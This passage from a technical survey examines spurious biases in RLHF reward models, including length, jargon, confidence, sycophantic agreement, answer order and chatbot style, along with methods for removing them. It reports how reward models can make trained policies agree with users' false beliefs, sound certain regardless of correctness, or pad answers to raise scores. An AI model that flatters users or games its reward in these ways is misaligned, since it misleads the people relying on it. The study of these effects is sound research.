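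The paper's simulations violate it in several ways. Moya and colleagues say their theory does not require a Bradley-Terry annotator, and in one simulation they set the mean and covariance of the differences directly, with no annotator. In another, the labels also depend on the spurious features, which amounts to a preference for length. The neural-network test uses noisy signs of quality. In the example with $c$ and $L$, noise doubles the variance of $c$ without changing how far chosen answers lead on it. Chosen answers then lead in length by 0.8 for every unit of their lead in $c$, but the covariance between the two features accounts for only 0.4.

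A model of the wrong form can have the same effect. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that human annotators tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when the difference was very large. A fixed bonus per word cannot describe such a preference. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing curve does not have this effect if the features are jointly normal, because it rescales all the weights together, so a weight of zero stays at zero.

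One simulation does use a correct model. Its features are correlated, and its labels depend only on the causal features. The weight on the spurious features rose above its predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. The researchers attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation. Unfinished training would also explain it, since the exact optimum gives the spurious features no weight.

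The two-feature example shows how slow the final stage can be. All scores are equal at the start, so the first step changes the weights in proportion to $\mu$, and the weight on length grows 80% as much as the weight on quality. In the straight-line approximation, the weight on length peaks at 0.34, when the weight on quality is 0.58, and then declines. It falls to 0.05 only after training has run more than eight times as long as it took to reach the peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would have a reward model that favors length even though the raters had no such preference.

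Theorem 5.3 concerns what happens when the association changes after training. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the expected log-likelihood on the comparisons that the model meets in use, and let $\theta_Q$ be the best weights for them. Let $\theta_P$ be the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\hat\theta$ the weights fitted to $n$ comparisons. Under some technical conditions, with high probability,

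$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \big[J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_P)\big] + \text{estimation error}.$$

Apart from a small term due to regularisation, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten, but the term in brackets does not depend on $n$. If the causal features keep the same average difference, the change in $J$ between training and use is roughly half of $\theta_s$ times the change in $\mu_s$, so harm requires both a nonzero weight on the spurious features and a shift in the association.

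With correctly specified labels, the spurious weight is zero and the term in brackets vanishes. The theorem shows that more data cannot remove a spurious weight that the training distribution produces, but it does not show that the distribution produces one. One of the accompanying simulations is hard to reconcile with a spurious weight of zero. Its listed settings make the labels depend only on the causal features and set the correlation to 0.75, yet accuracy with the correlation reversed stays just below chance however large the training set. The best fit to such labels should do equally well on both test sets, so the result probably depends on a setting that is specified only in the paper's code.

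Experiments with larger language models give mixed results. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained 162 models on data with planted irrelevant cues, such as a word that appeared in the chosen answer but not the rejected one. They planted the cues in either 10% or 90% of the pairs. Accuracy often fell at the higher rate, but models trained on preferences did about as well or slightly better on arithmetic problems. That does not prove that they ignored the cue, because a correct solution with an unnecessary word is still correct.

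### What can supply the missing information

The remedy depends on the cause.

| Why the score rises with length | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reward length | They confirm the preference | A separate judgement of quality, or a decision to overrule the raters |
| Length and quality move together exactly | None | Pairs in which the two come apart |
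| The model sees quality imperfectly | The weight settles at a value above zero | A better reading of quality, or pairs known to be equally good |
| The model has the wrong form | The error remains | A more flexible model |
| Training stopped early | Little | Longer training |

Edited answers can show whether a fault lies in the raters or in the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the choices of people and of four reward models on pairs in which one response is an edited version of the other. The edits cover length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. If people are indifferent to an edit and the reward model is not, the raters' taste cannot explain the model's preference.

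Whoever edits answers to make training pairs has to know which features to hold constant. The mathematical justification for training on edited pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on causal attributes and that these attributes do not influence the spurious ones. Length often violates the second assumption, since an answer with more facts usually needs more words.

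Raters can also explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds written reasons to comparisons of robot behavior. As the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, methods without reasons soon stopped improving, which the paper attributes to their reliance on spurious features. The method with reasons kept improving. A lawyer who writes "this one cites the right statute" gives a reason that the choice alone would not reveal. That may not be the real reason, though, if the lawyer was also swayed by length without noticing.

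Using experts and allowing extra time help when raters judge by length because they can't check the content. But expertise did not make the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* indifferent to length. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest they may have been this fast partly because they used shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. Scoring each document against a detailed rubric took 4.7 minutes, and the better document then came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, a lower rate than in the direct comparisons. Because the better document was almost always longer, the lower rate could mean either that length affects rubric scores less or that rubric scores are a worse measure of quality.

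If two answers are equally good but differ in length, a consistent difference in their scores cannot reflect quality. One training method is based on such ties, but someone still has to judge that the answers are equally good.

The remaining choice is a value judgment about the model's purpose. Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious because, "by design", it should not determine what the policy does, even if it can influence annotators. They also assume that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. A spurious feature can influence annotators without changing their preferences only if "preferences" means something other than the labels, such as what raters would choose on reflection.

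Even after reflection, people would want answers of different lengths. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines preferences attributed to different kinds of people. In its data, preferred and rejected answers have about the same length on average, but the answers preferred by AI professors are clearly longer. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Whether these cases count as failures depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy the annotators. A developer who serves both the professor and someone reading on a phone must decide whose wishes the score should follow, or give the reward model information about who is asking.

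## What current reward models respond to: length, flattery, confidence and style

One way to find out what a reward model's score depends on is to change one feature of an answer and compare the scores of the two versions. This tests counterfactual invariance if the edit changes nothing else. Another way is to look for correlations between features and scores in a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. These correlations test independence, or separation if quality is held constant. The two methods can give opposite results for the same reward model.

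### Length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. One, based on the language model DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The other four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark, RewardBench 2. The researchers took a wrong answer, a correct answer and a language model's expanded version of the correct answer for each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171 and the expanded ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

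| Reward model | Correct answer as first written | Correct answer, expanded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse after the expansion. Expansion must have reversed the AllenAI model's ranking on at least 25% of the questions.

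Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. Such selection is standard in the industry, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The paper describes one series of reward models as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting. Those models were trained on 26 million comparisons chosen from a pool of 40 million.

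The mathematics test comes close to testing counterfactual invariance, but it is more lenient because an expanded answer may lose points as long as it still scores higher than a wrong one. This seems reasonable because few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem. Expanding an answer also changes more than its length. The language model was instructed to explain each step thoroughly and add context, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have introduced mistakes. Some of the newer reward models' losses could therefore be justified.

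On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama. Skywork-Llama therefore tends to give longer responses higher scores, even though it penalised the expanded mathematics answers. These findings are compatible because the correlation can come from pooling different prompts or from a real link between length and quality. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations were much weaker, averaging 0.10 in size on general prompts and 0.08 on mathematics. These same-prompt correlations are more relevant to best-of-N selection, but they still don't hold quality constant.

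The older preference for length persists in some process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them more verbosely, without changing their meaning or correctness. The longer steps consistently scored higher. Duplication is a cleaner test than rewording because it adds no information, and it is hard to think of a reason to reward it.

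Another kind of test uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes such pairs from a public chatbot site and keeps those in which the longer response is at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors length will do badly on these pairs, but one that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right, so this test cannot detect overcorrection. To test separation, with the user's choice standing in for quality, we would also need the error rate on pairs in which the user preferred the longer response.

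### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

A language model that adds jargon to an answer, for example, may also fix the grammar or smooth the style, so comparing the new version with the original would mix these effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces this problem by rewriting each answer twice. The language model adds jargon in the first rewrite and removes it in the second, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions. Any change that the model makes every time it rewrites a text then appears in both.

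They did this for 100 questions per feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of comparisons. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure (putting the answer in a list).

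These percentages are easy to misread. If people choose the edited version with probability $h$ and the model chooses it with probability $m$, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they disagree with probability

$$\tfrac12 - 2\left(h-\tfrac12\right)\left(m-\tfrac12\right).$$

If people and models each choose the list 90% of the time, independently of each other, they disagree on only 18% of pairs. A disagreement rate of 15% therefore shows that both favor lists, but not that they agree about which answers should be lists. A rate above 50% is more informative because, if the choices are independent, it requires one to favor lists and the other to favor the alternative.

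The correlations support this reading. Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data favored jargon only weakly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. For structure, the figure was 65.5%. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their data. Jargon, like length, may be weak evidence of quality in ordinary answers, but the edit adds jargon without adding expertise.

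Rewriting twice does not remove other changes that come with the feature being varied. In one example, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version specifies at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol, so it also contains more information and more jargon. A preference for it could be partly a preference for information. The vague version, by contrast, omits the specific benefits and how they come about, so a preference for it is harder to justify.

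This test also differs from counterfactual invariance because it compares the model with people. A model passes if an edit affects its choices as it affects people's. If people favor lists more than they should, a model that favors lists to the same degree passes. For most features, the judges were online workers whose task took three to four minutes, which leaves little time to check facts.

### Confidence

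Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalise doubt. They presented the same answer both directly and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging a correct answer made the reward models less likely to score it above a direct wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

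Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. Hedging should therefore lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so the reward model should not ignore it completely. The value of hedging depends on whether the answer is correct, just as the value of extra words depends on the prompt in the earlier example of prompts that ask for a certain length. If we measured quality by correctness alone, separation would be too strict, because it would require direct and hedged correct answers to have the same distribution of scores.

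Most of the models came closer to applying a fixed penalty for hedging. When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged one higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. The AllenAI model was an exception on one set of questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

A fixed penalty for hedging could arise if hedged answers in the training data were more often wrong, which would make hedging evidence of low quality. But there is least reason to reward confidence when the reward model cannot check the answer. Skywork-Llama scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version on nearly every mathematics question, including those where it had ranked a wrong answer highest. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

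In a second test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. The correlation between the highest-scoring label and the answer's correctness was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

### Flattery and agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for flattery in the data used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and predicted raters' choices from those features. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of being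 chosen by more than about six percentage points. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. The analysis holds the other features constant, so it resembles a test of separation, but it tests raters' choices instead of a model's scores and relies on GPT-4 to judge quality.

The researchers also used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select answers. It selected less truthful answers than it did when they added a request for truthful answers to its prompt. The model therefore had some of the information needed to favor true answers, but its ordinary scores did not fully reflect it.

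Fein and colleagues tested agreement more directly by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when there was no suggestion. The table shows how often each model favored the suggested answer once it was added.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
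| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The left-hand column should be zero, because each model had already favored the correct answer. Like the earlier comparison of Canberra and Sydney, this test concerns separation, with truth as the measure of quality.

The right-hand column shows that DeBERTa abandoned the correct answer on about 40% of questions even when the user suggested it, so much of its apparent deference may be general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. The AllenAI model almost never abandoned a correct answer that the user suggested, but it adopted the user's wrong answer 58.3% of the time. When we compare the two columns, the user's opinion had the largest effect on the AllenAI model, even though DeBERTa has the highest figure in the left-hand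 column.

Even this comparison may overstate deference, because the suggestion also puts the answer into the prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", moved language models towards it at least half as much as saying that a professor had endorsed it. Developers build reward models from language models, so reward models may have the same weakness. A version of the test that mentions an answer without endorsing it would separate the effect of the mention from deference.

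In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where flattery means praise and affirmation, people chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and reward models chose it about as often. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, so most had no correct answer against which to judge the flattery.

### How training turns a preference for agreement into behavior

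*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* examines how reward model scores relate to a policy's behavior. For each prompt in which a user stated a false belief, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

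The exact solution to the training problem shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the same average over the rest. After training, the probability of agreement is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If every agreeing response leads by 0.2 points and $\beta$ is 0.1, then $m_1/m_0$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A starting model that agrees 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time, but one that agrees 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.7%. A starting model that rarely accepts false claims therefore has some protection against a biased reward model.

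Average scores predict the direction of the change only when training pressure is weak. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement falls to 49% when $\beta$ is 5 but rises to 85% when $\beta$ is 1, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing responses with very high scores.

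The paper traces the difference in average scores to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the difference equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. The agreeing response can therefore win in most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if raters choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model will favor corrections on average.

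The researchers conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. The earlier comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives this mixed support. Users of Chatbot Arena and people in the Community Alignment dataset both rate responses to their own prompts, but only the Chatbot Arena users clearly favored agreement. The two datasets also differ in their instructions and participants, so the comparison does not settle the question.

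Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily stop a reward model from favouring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma judged responses using the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's judgements still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined scoring instructions for automated judges. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small language model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with emphasis than with suppression. The effect is modest given that they chose the values for this purpose. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

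Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports training reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data. The reward models differed in their value biases, and these differences matched those between the base models.

Yao and colleagues found a similar split in the behavior of 13 versions of open language models at different stages of training. The base models, which had not been trained as assistants, already gave weight to claims in a prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user simply objected, but every version with later training gave it up more often than its base model did. In one family, this behavior was strongest after training on example conversations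 and then decreased with preference training, so sycophancy in an assistant does not prove that its reward model is sycophantic.

### Answer order and familiar styles

The cleanest edit in the study by Fein and colleagues changes only the order of a question's answer choices. The researchers placed the correct answer in each position in turn, so its position is ancillary for correctness. The statistical conditions therefore don't conflict, and the edit causes no loss of quality that would justify a change in score.

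All five models still responded to the order of the answer options. When mathematics questions listed the options in a sentence, accuracy differed by 37 percentage points for DeBERTa and 24 for Skywork-Llama depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. DeBERTa did better when it came last, and the newer models did better when it came first. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap was only about two to three points for the newer models, so a reward model that passes a test of order on one subject can still fail it on another.

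Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model compared with a panel of others. A response that is unusually probable under Llama, for example, counts as Llama-like. The correlations between this measure and the reward models' scores averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for some language models.

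This analysis tests for independence, and even a perfect reward model would fail that test if some language models write better answers than others. The correlations therefore cannot show how much of the link between style and score is bias.

### Traces of how the data were collected

The experiments by Verhoeven and colleagues give better evidence on style because they compare the reward model's predictions with raters' choices. They used PRISM, which contains about 58,000 pairs of responses from 21 chatbots, and an English-language part of Community Alignment, which contains 137,000 pairs. Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 training subsets. The researchers defined memorisation as the probability that a reward model gives to the rater's choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If these are 80% and 35%, for example, memorisation is 45 percentage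 points, and the model has learned something about that pair that it could not learn from the others.

The researchers described each response by 84 features, added the datasets' metadata, and trained a small network to predict memorisation. Chatbot identity mattered most in PRISM. Reward models predicted that the generally popular chatbots would win and had to memorise the cases in which those chatbots lost.

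All responses to a prompt in Community Alignment come from the same chatbot, so this shortcut was not available and information about the users mattered more. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Their English and the topics they discussed did not differ from the others', but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

A policy can raise its score by imitating the style of a popular chatbot, without writing better answers. The policy cannot change when a rater joined a study, but a reward model that depends on such details may predict new users' preferences poorly.

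Length behaved more like a general rule. On unseen pairs, reward models were more accurate when the rater had chosen the longer, more complex response than when the rater had chosen the simpler one. This violates separation if we treat the rater's choice as the measure of quality. In many of the most heavily memorised pairs, the preferred answer was very short, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise cases in which raters preferred a refusal.

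Flattery had little effect overall, except when a response accepted the user's framing of a question without challenge. When only the preferred response did this, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs, so they had not simply learned to score agreement higher.

Verhoeven and colleagues caution that these are associations, not causal effects. Each pair was absent from only five training subsets, so the estimates for unseen pairs are noisy, and the features explain only 33–39% of the variation in memorisation. The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter language model, although a smaller set of tests with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The researchers suggest evaluating reward models on chatbots and user groups absent from the training data, to keep such shortcuts from inflating test results.

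## Removing a feature from the score or from the internal representation

A developer who knows that a reward model favors some feature can correct the score after training, or change the training so that the network's internal representation of an answer no longer reveals the feature. Other methods don't require the developer to specify a feature, and try to learn a representation that holds only what matters for quality. These methods enforce different conditions, often not the ones their names suggest.

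### Subtracting length from the score

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each word or token. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per token. The policy trained with it averaged 61.4% on nine benchmarks, below the 62.8% of the model it started from. If raters reward length at a constant rate and the developer knows that rate, a penalty at that rate recovers true quality exactly. But the developer cannot learn the rate from comparisons alone, and a penalty at the wrong rate leaves some bias or creates a new one.

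*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), estimates the correction from the scores themselves. It fits the average score at each length by locally weighted regression and subtracts that average from every score, so the reward model needs no retraining. A simple case shows what this removes. Suppose that the score is $r = q + \gamma L$, where $q$ is true quality and $L$ is length, and that average quality also rises by $\kappa$ points per word. A straight-line regression of score on length then has slope $\gamma + \kappa$. Subtracting the fitted line leaves, up to a constant,

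$$r - (\gamma+\kappa)L = q - \kappa L.$$

The correction removes the reward model's bias, $\gamma$, whatever its size, but it also removes all the quality that goes with length on average. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.002 and $\kappa$ is 0.003. Padding an answer with 200 empty words raises the original score by 0.4 points and lowers the corrected one by 0.6. If a writer uses those 200 words to add the usual amount of quality, 0.6 points, the corrected score does not change. Subtracting group averages from the 100 answers did the same kind of damage.

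The straight-line correction makes the score uncorrelated with length, and the curved correction makes the average score the same at every length. Both conditions are weaker than independence, because the spread of scores can still vary with length. The corrected score equals true quality only if $\kappa$ is zero, meaning that length is unrelated to average quality.

Pooling different prompts causes a separate error. Suppose a reward model scores two recipe answers of 100 and 200 words at 0, and two essay answers of 900 and 1,000 words at 2. It does not favor length on either prompt, and the difference between prompts is harmless. A regression across the four answers still gives a slope of about 0.0025 points per word, so the correction lowers the longer answer to each prompt by about a quarter of a point relative to the shorter one. Fein and colleagues warn that corrections judged by statistics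 pooled over prompts may not help best-of-N selection, which compares answers to the same prompt. Fitting the slope to differences within prompts would avoid this error, but it would still remove quality that correlates with length.

ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds the correction into training. The reward model has two linear outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the comparisons and penalizes any correlation between the quality output and length. The developer then discards the length output. If the length output is a multiple of length, the quality output can be uncorrelated with length only if it equals the regression residual, $q - \kappa L$. ODIN would then lose the same part of quality as the regression. Li, Cheng and colleagues object that such penalties detect only linear relationships. For example, a score that favors medium-length answers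 could escape the penalty.

### Rescaling rewards within a group of answers

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a penalty. Their method, GR3, works with a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. GR3 first replaces the reward $R$ with

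$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an answer of average length keeps 67% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 50%.

Suppose every answer in a group is wrong and gets zero reward before any adjustment for length. Under an ordinary length penalty, the rewards then differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation scales even a tiny penalty up to full size, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length factor, every wrong answer still gets zero, and the policy learns nothing about length from this group.

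On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, GR3 scored 44.0% with an average of 8,760 tokens per answer. Standard training scored 41.0% with 12,885 tokens, and training that cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens scored 32.5%. On an easier set of problems, GR3 used less than half as many tokens as standard training and was slightly more accurate.

These results do not rely on an independence condition. A program that checks mathematical answers already ignores length, so its reward has no length bias to remove. GR3 penalizes length relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the penalty adapts to the problem.

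Applying GR3 to a learned reward model takes more care, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Suppose a 100-word answer scores 1 and a 300-word answer scores 2, with $\alpha = 1$ and an average length of 200. After rescaling, they get 0.67 and 0.80, so the longer answer still wins. If we first add one point to both scores, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, they get 1.33 and 1.20, and the shorter answer wins. With negative scores, the method would reward length. The paper's analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a developer would have to convert the scores to that range, and the choice of conversion would affect how strongly the method penalizes length.

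Published training recipes for reasoning models also adjust the reward for length, usually by adding a bonus or penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues summarise two from 2025. The recipe for Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 gives the shortest correct answer in a group a bonus and the longest a penalty of the same size, while wrong answers can lose points for length but never gain them. ByteDance's DAPO penalises answers for length only as they approach a fixed limit. Companies have published much less about how they correct the reward models behind their chatbots. Researchers at Meta, Alibaba and Amazon helped develop several of the methods described below, but they tested them on public data and small open models, so the results do not show what those companies use in production.

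### Penalising what the representation reveals

Wang and colleagues sort training answers into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins. If $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) finds the function in a large family of smooth functions whose average differs most between two distributions, and measures that difference. It responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. With a suitable family, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so a penalty of zero means the score is independent of the bin.

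Wang and colleagues derive their method from the formal definition of counterfactual invariance. They show that independence is a necessary condition for it, and they penalise departures from independence. Their other version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers, which approximates separation. It did better against the stock phrase "Yes, you are right".

They also compared the two versions on customer reviews. They selected the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as price or music, and measured how far that concept biased the trained policy towards a positive verdict. The separate penalties left less bias than the single penalty for eight of the nine concepts. This fits the theorem by Veitch and colleagues, which prescribes separation when selection depends on both the feature and the label. But the separate penalties sometimes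 reduced accuracy a lot. On film reviews that mentioned music, accuracy was 74% with an ordinary reward model, 56% with the separate penalties and 88% with the single penalty.

When the feature was length, both versions produced policies with higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Heavier penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking. Wang and colleagues interpret this shift as reduced bias, though overcorrection would have the same effect.

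Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several named features at once. Their method, PRISM, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\lambda_1 K(y_c,y_r)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

Each $\Phi_j$ measures a feature, such as length or flattery. The kernel $K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Training therefore puts more weight on pairs with similar features, where the shortcut is of little use. This effect must be small, because Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, which adds about 5% to the weight of a perfectly matched pair whose answers have equal scores. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of the method's effect, and like ODIN's penalty it detects only linear relationships.

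The paper's theory treats changes in length or tone as a group of transformations and averages over all of them to get a kernel that none of them can alter. The mathematics requires every transformation to be reversible and to preserve distances between representations. Edits to text do not meet these requirements, because two different answers can have the same summary, which means that summarizing cannot be reversed and does not preserve the distance between them. Instead of averaging over edits, the training loss uses character counts, a measure of vocabulary and ratings from GPT-4o. The theory may have inspired the method, but its guarantees apply to a different kernel.

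The ratings include helpfulness and creativity alongside flattery. Penalising the correlation between reward and helpfulness would make little sense for most chatbots, but the independence condition does not rule this out. PRISM nevertheless scored 87.8% on RewardBench, slightly above the best earlier method that Ye and colleagues list. On RM-Bench, a test that varies style separately from correctness, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Despite this, it was right only 46.9% of the time, worse than chance, on the hard part of that test, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

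Li, Cheng and colleagues replace correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. If $\hat C$ is the preference that the reward model predicts and $b$ records which answer is longer, their method, DIR, aims to maximise

$$I(\hat C; x,y_1,y_2)-\lambda\, I(\hat C; b).$$

The ordinary training loss bounds the first term. For the second, a small classifier predicts $b$ from the difference between the two answers' internal representations. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to make the classifier fail. The penalty is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct value of $b$, minus the average log-probability it gives to the $b$ values of all pairs in the batch. If the longer answer wins half the pairs and the classifier always gives the correct value a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.1. If the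 classifier can only guess, giving each value 50%, the penalty is zero. A low penalty can also mean that the classifier is too weak to find information that is still in the representations.

This algorithm was derived from an information-theoretic objective that requires the predicted preference to be independent of length, but the implementation enforces a different condition. The classifier's input is the chosen answer's representation minus the rejected one's, so it has to distinguish pairs that the longer answer won from pairs that the shorter one won. Making these pairs indistinguishable is close to separation, which requires independence from length only given the rater's label. If raters favor longer answers, separation can preserve that bias.

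DIR modestly reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, from 0.53 to 0.47. Policies trained with it averaged 66.2% on the nine benchmarks, up from 62.8% for the starting model, but about three-quarters of the gain came from one trivia test. On a general chat benchmark, the policy trained with DIR won 54% of comparisons with the starting model while writing shorter answers.

Results were clearer for formatting, where Li, Cheng and colleagues had planted the bias. They added training pairs in which a bold or bulleted version was falsely labeled as better than the same text without formatting. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89% of the time, and DIR reduced this to 51%. Deleting the planted pairs reduced the formatting bias equally well, but the resulting reward model did worse on other tests.

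### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model by changing its internal representation directly. They start with pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as a concise and an expanded version of the same correct answer. They average the representation $h$ over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. When the reward model scores a new answer, they remove the component along that direction:

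$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The difference between the two averages lies entirely along $p$, so the projection removes it. If the reward is a weighted sum of the components of $h$, the two groups then have the same average score, so the average effect of the edit is zero on the texts used to find the direction. Counterfactual invariance would require the effect to be zero for every answer.

In the table, the accuracy columns show how often the reward model scored an expanded correct answer above a wrong one. The hedging columns show how many percentage points of accuracy it lost when the correct answer was hedged.

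| Reward model | Accuracy, expanded answers: before | After | Loss from hedging: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
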